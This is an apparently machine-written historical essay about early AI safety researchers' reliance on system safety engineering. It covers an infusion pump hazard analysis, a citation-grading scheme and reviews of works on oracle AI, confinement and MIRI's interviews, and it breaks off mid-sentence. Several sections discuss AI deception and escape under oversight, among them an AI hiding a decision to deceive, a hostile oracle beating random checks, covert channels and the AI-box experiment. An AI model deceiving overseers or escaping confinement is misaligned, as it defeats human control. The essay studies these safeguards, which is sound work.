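# Disciplinary backgrounds and citation habits of early AI safety researchers

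## System safety engineering, and how to tell a borrowed concept from a borrowed method

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It became a distinct field between about 2000 and 2016. System safety engineering is decades older. Its practitioners identify, analyse and control hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisations, throughout the system's life. They work on aircraft, reactors, railways, weapons and medical devices. Engineers first applied the systems theory behind much of the modern discipline to missile and early-warning systems in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one of the discipline's methods.

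Few early AI safety researchers had worked as safety engineers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 (since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The rationalist community grew around them, made up of people who met through the forum LessWrong and cared about reasoning well and about the risk from advanced AI. Many had studied mathematics, philosophy or computer science, and some had no degree. Machine learning researchers joined in larger numbers from about 2015. These backgrounds raise the question of how much system safety engineering the researchers read, and whether they adopted its procedures or mainly its vocabulary. Part of the answer is in their reference lists, but a reader needs to know the procedures to find it.

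### An infusion pump, from losses to monitoring

A patient-controlled analgesia pump (PCA pump) delivers an opioid into a patient's vein to relieve pain, often after an operation. A nurse loads the drug and programs the rate, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Too much opioid slows breathing and can stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these pumps, and its non-binding guidance for manufacturers, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), covers most of a safety engineer's work in about 35 pages.

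The engineer first identifies the losses to prevent. Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything of value that stakeholders are unwilling to lose, including lives and health but possibly also a vehicle, a mission or a reputation. For the pump, the most important is the patient's life. The engineer then draws the system's boundary, and Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant have some control over a release of radioactive material but none over the wind, so the boundary includes only the release.

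The FDA counts the tubing, the hospital network, the user, the room and the patient as part of the "infusion pump system". The patient is included because the patient presses the button, and a designer who leaves the patient out will probably not treat frequent pressing as something the design should address.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Delivering more opioid than the patient can tolerate is a hazard, but Leveson and Thomas's rule excludes "battery failure" because it names a component and is therefore a cause. They recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, and FDA lists four for the whole pump: an error in delivery, the wrong therapy, contamination and physical injury. However, FDA's more detailed tables list battery failure as a hazard, and ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical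 devices, counts any potential source of harm as one. So one can infer little from the word alone about which method, if any, a writer used.

Next the engineer traces causes, using named methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer goes down the parts list and asks how each part can fail and what would follow. For example, a key might stick, so that the pump registers the wrong dose, or the speaker might break, so that nobody hears the alarm.

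Fault tree analysis runs the other way, from one unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Take over-infusion, $T$. Suppose, simplifying a lot, that it happens if the pumping mechanism is out of calibration ($C$), or if a nurse enters the wrong drug concentration ($W$) and the pump's dose-limit check fails to stop it ($M$). Then

$$T = C \lor (W \land M), \qquad P(T) \approx P(C) + P(W)\,P(M)$$

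when the events are rare and independent. With made-up figures of 1 in 50,000 infusions for $C$, 1 in 1,000 for $W$ and 1 in 100 for $M$, the calibration branch contributes twice as much risk as the data-entry branch, and the engineer knows where to spend money first. The multiplication holds only if no common cause produces both $W$ and $M$, such as a hurried nurse who mistypes the concentration and then overrides the warning.

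Engineers use both FMEA and fault trees to look for things that break. Leveson and Thomas object that in systems with a lot of software, accidents also happen when everything works as specified. Their examples include the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where it is hard to say which part failed. The lander's legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

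System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson's own method, is meant for such cases. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, asks of each command how it could be unsafe, and then looks for reasons why the unsafe command might occur. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- nobody gives it, or nobody follows it, when safety requires it;
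- giving it creates a hazard;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

The pump's command "deliver a bolus", for example, is hazardous if the patient's breathing is already slowing. The software could still give it then, because it receives no information about breathing. The button works, the motor works and the code meets its specification, so an FMEA of the pump's parts would find no failure. A fault tree could include the case, but only if the analyst had already thought of it, and Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, lists flawed requirements among the causes that fault trees overlook. Leveson and Thomas go further, claiming that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and more, at lower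 cost. They developed the method and cite workshop presentations as support, so this claim calls for some caution. The narrower point, that accidents can happen without any component failing, doesn't depend on it.

Real analyses are much bigger than this sketch. Thiagarajan, Larson and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Risk Analysis for an Open-Source PCA Pump Using AADL Error Modeling*, used a pump model with 121 component types and implementations. They annotated components with the errors each could produce, pass on or absorb. Software then traced the effects of too-frequent button presses forwards through the design, or traced an over-infusion backwards to its possible causes. The software could not identify the hazards to analyze. Thiagarajan and colleagues write that the analyst needs domain knowledge, experience, clinical trials and the medical literature to do that.

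After listing the hazards and their causes, the engineer restates each hazard as a constraint, such as that the pump must not deliver more than a set amount of opioid in a set time. One way to enforce this is a lockout interval, usually 6 to 15 minutes, during which further presses of the button have no effect. Fazio and Firestone explain the lockout in *Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression*, a commentary on a patient whom staff found unresponsive and who later died. Because a dose limit doesn't monitor the patient, the STPA scenario above points to a further constraint, that a person or another device must notice slow breathing in time to act. The lockout also needs its own analysis, since a safety mechanism can cause harm too. FDA asks manufacturers to apply the four questions about unsafe commands to each such mechanism, and credits the questions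 in a footnote to Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*.

The engineer then needs evidence that the constraints hold. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) gives the example of a pump that must sound an alarm at least 10 and at most 15 minutes before its battery runs out. Test results can show that it does, provided the testers used both old and new batteries and varied the electrical load, because battery age and load affect how fast the charge drops. An analysis of the algorithm that estimates the remaining charge strengthens the evidence.

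A pump can pass the 10-minute test and still be dangerous on a ward where the nurse needs 12 minutes to arrive, or where other equipment drowns out the alarm. If the warning comes too early, the nurse may ignore it. A safety case makes the reasoning behind a figure like 10 minutes explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Weinstock and Goodenough start with the claim "The GIP is safe for use on patients" (GIP being their generic infusion pump) and break it down into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. Their battery requirement supports the claim that a caregiver hears of the problem soon enough, which supports the claim that the design deals with battery exhaustion. They also write down what the pump cannot prevent, such as a doctor prescribing the wrong drug. A safety case uses FMEA tables, fault trees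 and STPA results as evidence or as the source of its claims, so it doesn't compete with those methods.

Safety engineers disagree about how strict the argument has to be. Weinstock and Goodenough want it to persuade a knowledgeable reviewer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step to be deductive, and accept that this can take more evidence.

"Acceptably" also needs a standard from outside the case. To pass FDA's legal test, most new pumps must be as safe and effective as one already on the market. Other industries use a numerical target. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, gives one death in $10^8$ hours as an acceptable risk for a truck on a freeway. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that any engineer of a critical system has to answer the question "How good does it have to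 be?", and warn that everyday techniques do not scale to the confidence such systems need.

The engineer's job continues after the pump goes on sale. US manufacturers must tell FDA when they learn that a pump may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. They must report even if the pump has a fail-safe feature. *Insulin Pump Software Certification* gives a figure of nearly 17,000 adverse event reports on insulin pumps between October 2006 and September 2009. For infusion pumps in general, manufacturers sometimes entered the cause as "unknown", and later analysis traced many of these problems to the design. FDA's reviewers also use data from pumps in service to check the arguments in safety cases, so a bad enough record can reopen an accepted argument.

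### The canon and the training

Five names come up again and again in this literature, and they stand for quite different things.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads faster than people can step in. James Reason, a psychologist, introduced the Swiss cheese model, in which each barrier has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described how pressure to reduce costs and workload pushes organisations towards the edge of safe operation, and also studied the mental models that operators form of their machines. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who moved into aerospace engineering at MIT, treats safety as a control problem and built STPA on that idea. The standard IEC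 61508 covers electrical and programmable equipment that performs safety functions. It prescribes a whole life cycle of activities and sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the strictest level requires fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour.

These authors disagree about how to model accidents. Leveson and Thomas regard Reason's Swiss cheese model as essentially the same as the domino model, since both depict a chain of failures, and they offer their own model as the replacement. An author who cites both Reason and Leveson for "defence in depth" may be unaware of this disagreement.

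The sources also differ in how much method they contain, which matters when counting citations. Perrow's book offers a theory of why accidents happen but no procedure an engineer could apply to a pump. The same is largely true of Reason's Swiss cheese model, whereas IEC 61508 is nearly all procedure. A paper can therefore cite Perrow and Reason repeatedly without citing a single method, even if its author read them carefully.

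System safety engineers usually publish in journals such as *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* and *Safety Science*, and at conferences such as SAFECOMP and the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. Some work appears in more specialist outlets. Rising and Leveson (2018) published in the *Journal of Space Safety Engineering*, and Thiagarajan and colleagues presented their pump at a conference on model-based safety assessment. A machine learning researcher who follows NeurIPS and ICML would rarely come across any of these. The separation has weakened recently. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese technical terminology, cites work from the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium as well as Bloomfield and Rushby's contribution to a 2024 conference of the UK AI Safety Institute. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) introduces AI readers to the field through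 seven of Leveson's lessons, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

Most safety engineers start in another branch of engineering and specialise later, through a master's degree, short courses or work under someone senior. They learn some probability and human factors, the standards of their industry, and a good deal about past accidents. They develop much of their skill by doing hazard analyses with people who operate the equipment. Thiagarajan and colleagues note that many medical device companies are small and lack experienced safety staff. So even in safety-critical industries, people can have a standard without knowing how to apply it.

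### Counting references

Each entry in a reference list goes into one of five classes:

- system safety, meaning safety engineering and accident research;
- adjacent engineering, meaning formal verification (mathematical proof that a program or design meets its specification), control theory and computer security;
- machine learning;
- philosophy and social science;
- earlier writing on AI risk.

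A cited work's class depends on its subject, not on the author's degree or the place of publication. Perrow was a sociologist, but *Normal Accidents* is accident research, so it counts as system safety. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper also counts as system safety, although they presented it at an AI safety conference. Adjacent engineering, such as formal verification, needs its own class because a proof that software meets its specification would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander, whose specification was flawed. Counting formal verification as system safety would make some AI safety bibliographies look much closer to that discipline than they are.

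Every system safety reference then gets a grade according to what the citing author does with it. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Grade | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Mentioned | "Leveson and others have long studied accidents in aviation and nuclear power." |
| Concept used | "Following Leveson, we treat safety as a property of the whole deployment, operators included, and not of the model alone." |
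| Method described | "In Leveson's STPA, an analyst lists every command in the system and asks when giving or withholding it would be hazardous." |
| Method carried out on a named system | "We applied Leveson's STPA to the triage assistant Orchard and found 14 unsafe control actions, which Appendix B lists with their causes." |

Citations graded "Concept used" are concept citations, and those in the two grades below it in the table are method citations. A bare mention is neither. If an author cites the same work several times, the highest grade counts.

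Dietterich borrows a concept when he cites Leveson for the view that safety is a control problem, and he takes it seriously enough to ask who the controller is and what disturbs it. FDA cites *Engineering a Safer World* in a footnote for a method that it describes but does not carry out. It gives manufacturers the questions to ask without answering them for any particular pump. Weinstock and Goodenough do carry out a method, since they build their case in Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming safety arguments that Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York. Their pump is imaginary and they finished only the part about data entry, but the design is specific enough for a reviewer to find a hole in the argument, which seems the right test of whether a method has been carried out. A paper can also use different sources in different ways. Thiagarajan and colleagues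 carry out the risk analysis of ISO 14971 on their pump but only mention earlier applications of STPA to medical devices.

The line between a mention and a borrowed concept is the hardest to draw, and careful readers will sometimes disagree about it. They should seldom disagree about whether an author has carried out a method, because doing so produces identifiable work, such as a list of hazards, a fault tree, a table of unsafe commands, or an argument supported by evidence.

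### What citations cannot show

People read things they never cite. In an extreme case, Leveson and Thomas deliberately left references to other work out of their handbook, apart from a few footnotes, because they were writing for practitioners. Counting its references would suggest that one of the standard guides to system safety drew on almost no work in the field. Readers can sometimes recognize an uncited influence, as when an author uses the four questions about unsafe commands without naming a source, but not when the author absorbed only a general attitude.

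It is at least as easy to make the opposite error and read too much into a citation. Anyone can pick up the Swiss cheese picture from a slide or an encyclopedia and attach Reason's name to it without opening his books. A reference shows only that the author knew the work existed and wanted readers to see it there. This is one reason to put more weight on the higher grades, since an STPA is much harder to fake than a mention.

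People also learn about methods through conversation, which citations may not record. Weinstock and Goodenough thank colleagues at a device manufacturer, a university, a children's hospital and FDA, including FDA's Richard Chapman. Five years later, FDA's pump guidance cites their report in a footnote and lists Chapman as the contact for questions about safety cases. The footnote does not show that the two organisations had been discussing safety cases since 2005 or 2006. AI researchers may have learned about hazard analysis in the same way, from a friend in aerospace or a visitor at a workshop, and their bibliographies would not show it. Acknowledgements, interviews and CVs can fill some of these gaps. For most authors, though, a missing citation is weak evidence that they had never heard of a method, and much better evidence that they did not use it in that document.

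## 2000–2013: Philosophers, programmers and self-taught writers set out the problem

Seven people wrote much of the early work on controlling advanced AI, and none had trained as a safety engineer. Yudkowsky left school after the eighth grade and taught himself. Bostrom had a doctorate in philosophy and worked at his Oxford institute with Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, and Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had specialised in biometrics, which identifies people by their bodies or behaviour. Joshua Fox was a software developer and a research associate of the Singularity Institute. Kaj Sotala had studied cognitive science.

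The early AI safety researchers' training shaped the tools they used. Armstrong used a measure from the mathematics of computation to argue that one kind of AI is easier to make safe than another, and Yampolskiy wanted to extend biometrics to AIs. None of them came from a field with a comparable literature on accidents or fail-safe design, and for those subjects they mostly relied on general knowledge and on each other.

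### Engineering ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to build an AI that would keep benefiting people as it rewrote itself. His starting rule was that AI designers should be conservative in the way a bridge engineer is. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is conservative if they assume half the expected traffic, but the bridge's engineer is conservative if they assume ten times the traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to assume that the AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it could hide bad intentions, that its hardware makes errors, and that they themselves have made basic philosophical mistakes.

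Yudkowsky could not calculate a safety margin as a bridge engineer can, because he had no equivalent of the units used for loads and strengths. He also saw that a designer can always add assumptions until the problem becomes impossible. He advised overdesigning where it took little extra effort.

Yudkowsky also borrowed the idea of the flight recorder from aviation. Investigators use an aircraft's recorder to find out why it crashed, but he wanted to use one to catch an AI before it did harm. If the hardware is deterministic and the recorder stores every input with its exact timing, programmers can later rebuild the AI's state at any past moment. An AI that decided to deceive them might cover up the decision, but only after making it. The programmers would have unlimited time to find that moment, and could use tools that did not exist when it happened.

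Checking the AI's whole life takes as much computing power as the AI has used since it began. Yudkowsky thought the recorder would relieve anxiety far more than it reduced risk. He suggested a version that needs less computing power, in which a subsystem summarises the AI's thoughts in readable form and writes them to a log that nobody can alter. This works only if a wish to hide something is visible at the level the log records, a human reader can recognise it, and the log captures it before the hiding starts. A safety engineer would probably accept those three conditions as sensible. Yudkowsky took only the device from aviation, though, and cited nothing on how investigators use it.

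In another passage, Yudkowsky seems to have reinvented an old idea from industrial safety. He considered it unsafe for AIs to evolve by mutation, but as a precaution he proposed that such an AI screen each mutation twice, first with a tenth of its computing capacity and then with all of it. If a harmful mutation got past the first screen, the programmers would treat this as a "mock catastrophe" and abandon the scheme. He reasoned that harmful mutations get rarer as they get harder to spot, so about a thousand should get past only the first screen for every one that gets past both.

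Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, had made a similar argument about factories in 1931, when he estimated that there were 300 harmless accidents for every major injury. Safety researchers have disputed his ratio, partly because minor and severe accidents can have different causes. The same objection applies to the two screens, because a mutation that falls in a blind spot they share would give no warning.

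MIRI's edition of *Creating Friendly AI* lists 20 references. Six are fiction, including novels by Greg Egan and Terry Pratchett, five are about psychology or evolution, and three are about nanotechnology. None comes from system safety or related engineering fields. The closest is a 1946 Los Alamos report in which three physicists calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They studied a hazard, but their physical calculation would be no use for a different system.

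The list is only a rough guide to what Yudkowsky was reading in 2001. One entry was accessed in November 2012 and another is a 2002 paper, so somebody at MIRI must have compiled or updated the list later. His early readers were unlikely to fill the gap, because he sent the draft to transhumanists, people who want to improve human beings through technology. On a mailing list, he described the draft as an "open commentary" version for "the community first".

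### Biases and a nuclear reactor

By 2008 Yudkowsky was drawing on an academic literature for one part of the problem, the psychology of misjudging risk. He wrote two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The one on AI is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) begins by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. To show how suddenly a process can take off, he also retells a story from a history of the atomic bomb. In Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, a multiplication factor of only 1.0006 was enough for the chain reaction to keep growing.

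The other chapter surveys cognitive biases, relying heavily on the experiments of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It does cite a system safety source, the presidential commission's report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which Yudkowsky uses to illustrate hindsight bias. There had been warnings about the O-rings, the seals that failed, but he argues that NASA could have prevented the disaster only by acting on every warning that looked equally serious at the time.

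The counting scheme classes this as a mention because Yudkowsky uses the Challenger accident as an example and takes no theory or method from the report. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied the accident in 1996, asking how NASA's engineers and managers came to accept O-ring damage as normal over repeated flights. Her question could lead to changes in the organisation. Yudkowsky used the accident to warn about individual judgement, which was also the main focus of the early literature on AI risk.

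In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a reason why engineering practice might not apply to general AI at all. The designers of a nuclear reactor, they write, picture particular events inside it, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and make sure that none of these is catastrophic. This is roughly how hazard analysis works. They argue that the designers of a general AI can't do this, because it would act in situations and ways that nobody foresaw, so they would have to vouch for what it is trying to do. They compare this to an aeroplane engineer who promises that the plane is very safe but doesn't know whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium.

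This is a good argument against relying on a list of component failures. It is weaker against Leveson's approach, published in 2004, because an analyst can list many losses and unsafe commands without predicting what a particular AI will think of. Bostrom and Yudkowsky didn't consider that kind of analysis.

### Guarding an oracle

An AI's makers can try to contain it even if they cannot be sure what it is trying to do. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer paper he wrote with Sandberg and Bostrom, considers an AI that has no physical means of acting and only answers questions.

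Armstrong thought that such an oracle would be much easier to make safe than an AI that acts freely. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would disagree about which values to give a free AI, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. He expressed this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. A full account of human values is very long, and "stay in the box and tell the truth" should be much shorter. He still didn't think it would be short, because programmers would have to define "the oracle", including every modified copy of it, and "staying in", which has to allow waste heat to leave the box but forbid a laser.

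He then went through the available precautions:

- Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, buried in a concrete bunker and surrounded with explosives.
- Limits on communication, such as allowing only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined".
- Checks on behaviour, such as testing a random sample of the answers.
- Control of the AI's motivation, through rules, training by feedback, or a carefully designed utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes).

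Armstrong recommended layering these, since each is imperfect. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, but he didn't use the term or cite anyone on it.

Two of the checks run into problems that safety engineers know well. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, and checking a thousand of the replies at random. This would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, he writes, however many questions people ask. It would, on average. But if all thousand answers are correct, the checkers can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about

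$$\frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%.$$

Among a million answers, up to 3,000 could still be false, and a hostile oracle might need only one.

Armstrong also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would then go undetected only if all of them told the same one. The method assumes that the oracles fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption in 1986 with 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Armstrong doesn't mention this experiment, although it's the obvious evidence to consult. It doesn't refute his idea, because his oracles would also have different motives.

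His bibliography has 39 entries. None is a system safety or adjacent engineering reference, and nearly half are earlier writing on AI and its risks. The nearest is a 2010 article in the *Journal of Risk Research* by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, about estimating very small probabilities. They point out that a safety argument may itself be wrong. If $A$ means that the argument is sound and $X$ is the disaster, then

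$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

When an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, the second term usually dominates. People who write safety cases need to know this. But Armstrong never cites the article in his text, nor does he cite 17 other entries, including Kahneman's book on biases. In his conclusion he writes that people have long studied and refined real-world methods of control, but he cites no examples.

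### "AI Safety Engineering"

Yampolskiy and Fox put the name of the discipline, safety engineering, in the title of their paper *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They wrote it for the philosophy journal *Topoi*, expanding a talk Yampolskiy gave in October 2011 with the subtitle "Why machine ethics is a wrong approach". Their main complaint was that machine ethicists argued about which human moral theory to install in a machine, and mostly had in mind machines no cleverer than people. They argued that a superintelligent AI could get around any rule people imposed on it, so it would need the goal of doing what is good for people from the start, and would have to keep that goal as it improved itself.

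Yampolskiy and Fox therefore called for applied science and engineering to supplement philosophy, in a new field they named "AI Safety Engineering". For an AI modelled on the human brain, researchers would preserve the humanity of its values and protect them from moral or technical corruption. For an AI designed from scratch, they would define goals that help humanity and preserve those goals as the AI improved itself. "Engineering" here means building something rather than debating ethics. Yampolskiy and Fox don't describe a hazard analysis or a safety case.

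They use "trained AI safety engineers" in a narrower sense, for experts who decide which questions people may safely put to a confined AI. These experts should know the AI's design, its confinement and the latest work in machine ethics. A safe question has a fixed set of possible answers, and a human could verify the answer without the AI's help. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each needing three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. Because a human devised both cures, neither can be a trick, and the answer can be as short as one bit for each option. If the AI picks the wrong one, the cure is delayed by three years.

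This small hazard analysis is reasonable, but it leaves out what the scientist does with the answer. Someone who believes a superhuman intelligence has endorsed a drug might test it less carefully. An analyst who counted the scientist as part of the system, as the FDA counts the patient as part of the infusion pump system, would be more likely to consider this risk.

Yampolskiy and Fox suggest artimetrics for training. Yampolskiy had helped to found the field, which is concerned with identifying software agents, robots and virtual characters. It would extend CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, and would improve through contests with the writers of malicious software.

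Yampolskiy and Fox also took the idea of confinement from computer security, where Butler Lampson had described the problem for ordinary programs in 1973. For an AI, the problem is to stop it from exchanging any information with the outside world, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation. They cite Yampolskiy's 2012 paper for this. They describe the resulting protocol in some detail, so they did borrow a method, though from security. They regarded it as a stopgap that a superintelligence might well defeat.

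In the longer term they hoped for proof. Each generation of a self-improving AI should ideally be able to prove that it and its next upgrade are safe. They acknowledged a difficulty that Yudkowsky had raised in a 2011 talk, which comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean "$T$ proves $P$". The theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

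So if $T$ could prove, for every statement $P$, that $P is true if $T$ proves it, then $T$ would also prove every $P$, including $0 = 1$, which a consistent system can't do. An AI that reasons in $T$ therefore can't give blanket approval to a successor that also reasons in $T$, at least not in the obvious way. The problem is real, but it concerns what a reasoner can prove about itself, not whether its designers chose the right property to prove.

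They drew on medicine and biology for ways to control research. They proposed review boards like those that oversee experiments on human subjects. A board would decide whether a project might lead to general AI, and if so could supervise it, limit its funding or ban it. They also cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA.

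Yampolskiy and Fox's paper has 89 references, none of them to work on system safety. Nine are to work in adjacent engineering. Three of these are papers by Diana Gordon-Spears on assuring the behaviour of agents that adapt, all cited in one sentence. The other six are on security, and Yampolskiy and his co-authors wrote five of them. More than two dozen references are to work on machine ethics or robot rights, the literature the paper criticises.

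| Work | References | System safety | Adjacent engineering | Nearest to system safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere |
| *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* | 39 | 0 | 0 | Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg on tiny probabilities |
| Yampolskiy and Fox | 89 | 0 | 9 | Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA |

A broader definition of system safety could include the works in the last column. Each list would then have one system safety reference, but still no citation of a method from safety engineering.

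Yampolskiy and Fox's reliance on computer security is partly defensible, because an AI that plans its escape is more like an intruder than a worn-out part. But they also worry about design errors that multiply as a system grows more complex, random hardware faults, and a short circuit that alters some part of the AI. Safety engineers routinely study such problems, yet Yampolskiy and Fox cite no engineering source on them. Their list of the specialists that AI safety needs names decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists "among other specialists". They also ask readers to start new journals and conferences, although *Safety Science* and *Reliability Engineering & System Safety* had by then been published under those names for more than twenty years.

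### A shared reading list

Armstrong was writing at about the same time as Yampolskiy and Fox, but on a different continent, and their bibliographies have eight works in common: I. J. Good's 1965 essay on "ultraintelligent" machines, Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, David Chalmers's philosophical analysis of the singularity, Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that any advanced AI would have, Bostrom's article on existential risks, the long Oxford paper on oracles, and Yudkowsky's web page about his AI-box experiment. Together, these works cover the main arguments for expecting trouble from superintelligence, but none of them contains a fault tree.

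The AI-box experiment shows how this canon could take the place of research from other fields. Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and tried, using only text, to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to let him out. The gatekeeper would win ten dollars by refusing. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Yudkowsky succeeded in three of five attempts. Five role-plays with unpublished transcripts are enough to show that a gatekeeper can fail, but a designer can learn little from them about how often gatekeepers fail or what training or rules would help. Human factors researchers study those questions.

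Some of the canon existed only online. Yampolskiy and Fox cite two blog posts, a LessWrong post, a recording of a talk, and a message to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky had set up. They use the LessWrong post, Yudkowsky's 2007 warning against treating fiction as evidence, to argue against people who reason from Asimov's laws of robotics. Six years earlier, Yudkowsky had recommended Egan's novels for "concrete imagery" of life after superintelligence.

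Posts like these contained engineering comparisons too. In "The Proper Use of Humility" (2006), Yudkowsky praised the engineer who builds fail-safe mechanisms into a machine despite being certain that it will not fail. He told the *Challenger* story in both a 2007 post on hindsight bias and his book chapter. Readers of the forum could pick up a sound attitude to engineering from these examples. But the posts are about how to think, and readers would not learn from them how to choose a fail-safe mechanism or check whether it creates a new hazard.

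*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the two writers' blog arguments about how fast an AI could improve itself. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued from the history of economic growth, while Yudkowsky argued from evolution and Fermi's nuclear reactor.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute from 2011, borrowed a general habit of mind from computer security. The encyclopedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* reports that he advised researchers to adopt what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the "security mindset", which means imagining how a system could fail instead of how it will work. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from almost the same idea, but it also produces a written record in which a colleague can see what is missing.

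Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the field's proposals in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which MIRI issued in 2013. They sorted the proposals into actions society could take, external constraints on an AI, and internal constraints that its designers could build in. The survey has headings for confinement, under external constraints, and formal verification, under internal constraints, but none for hazard analysis or safety cases.

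## 2013–2015: MIRI interviews high-assurance engineers and chooses mathematics

In 2013 and 2014, MIRI published dozens of interviews with outside specialists on its blog. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, asked many of them how people make software trustworthy when lives depend on it. Very few of the engineers interviewed were safety engineers. After these interviews, MIRI committed itself to mathematics.

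### Who MIRI interviewed

MIRI's blog archive lists 68 interviewees for the two years, excluding its own staff and recorded strategy talks. Most of the interviews date from 2014, and MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) gives a total of 54 for that year.

| Field | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Formal verification and high-assurance software | 17 |
| AI and cognitive science | 13 |
| Mathematics, physics, and computing theory or hardware | 13 |
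| Control and robotics | 8 |
| Computer security | 3 |
| System safety engineering | 1 |
| Other (neuroscience, economics, philosophy, biosecurity and so on) | 13 |

Twelve of the 17 people in the first row clearly worked on verification or on programming languages and tools for it. Whether the other five did is a judgement call. One of the five is Diana Spears, whose papers on adaptive agents Yampolskiy and Fox had cited.

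John Ridgway, who had retired after 28 years in road traffic systems, was the only system safety engineer interviewed. John Fox, who trained as a psychologist and built medical AI, was close to the field because he had co-written a book on AI in hazardous applications. MIRI did not publish an interview with Leveson or John Rushby, but it is unclear from the archive whether Muehlhauser invited them.

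### What the engineers advised

Gerwin Klein had led the first project to produce a computer-checked proof that the core of a general-purpose operating system meets its specification. That core, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code, whereas Linux has a few million. Klein's main advice to MIRI was to design a system with verification in mind from the start, because engineers who find a serious problem at the end can do little about it.

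Klein gave the example of a device with a log that no other component may alter. To prove this directly, engineers would have to check every component that can write files. He would instead put a small filter in front of the file system to reject any attempt to write to the log. The engineers then have to verify the filter, and the operating system core has to ensure that nothing bypasses it.

For autonomous vehicles, Klein suggested a simplex architecture, which has two controllers. In a drone, for example, a complex controller does the flying while a simple one that engineers can verify checks that the drone stays within safe limits. If the drone leaves those limits, the simple controller takes over and lands it. Klein said this would not work for everything. He also doubted that anyone could verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, and thought people would have to deal with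 such a system more as they deal with other people.

Klein pointed Muehlhauser to a paper by Rushby, *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*. As Klein explained it, a system can fail because its designers got something wrong, or because a part overheats or somebody drops it into a volcano. If $F$ is failure and $C$ means that the design is correct, then

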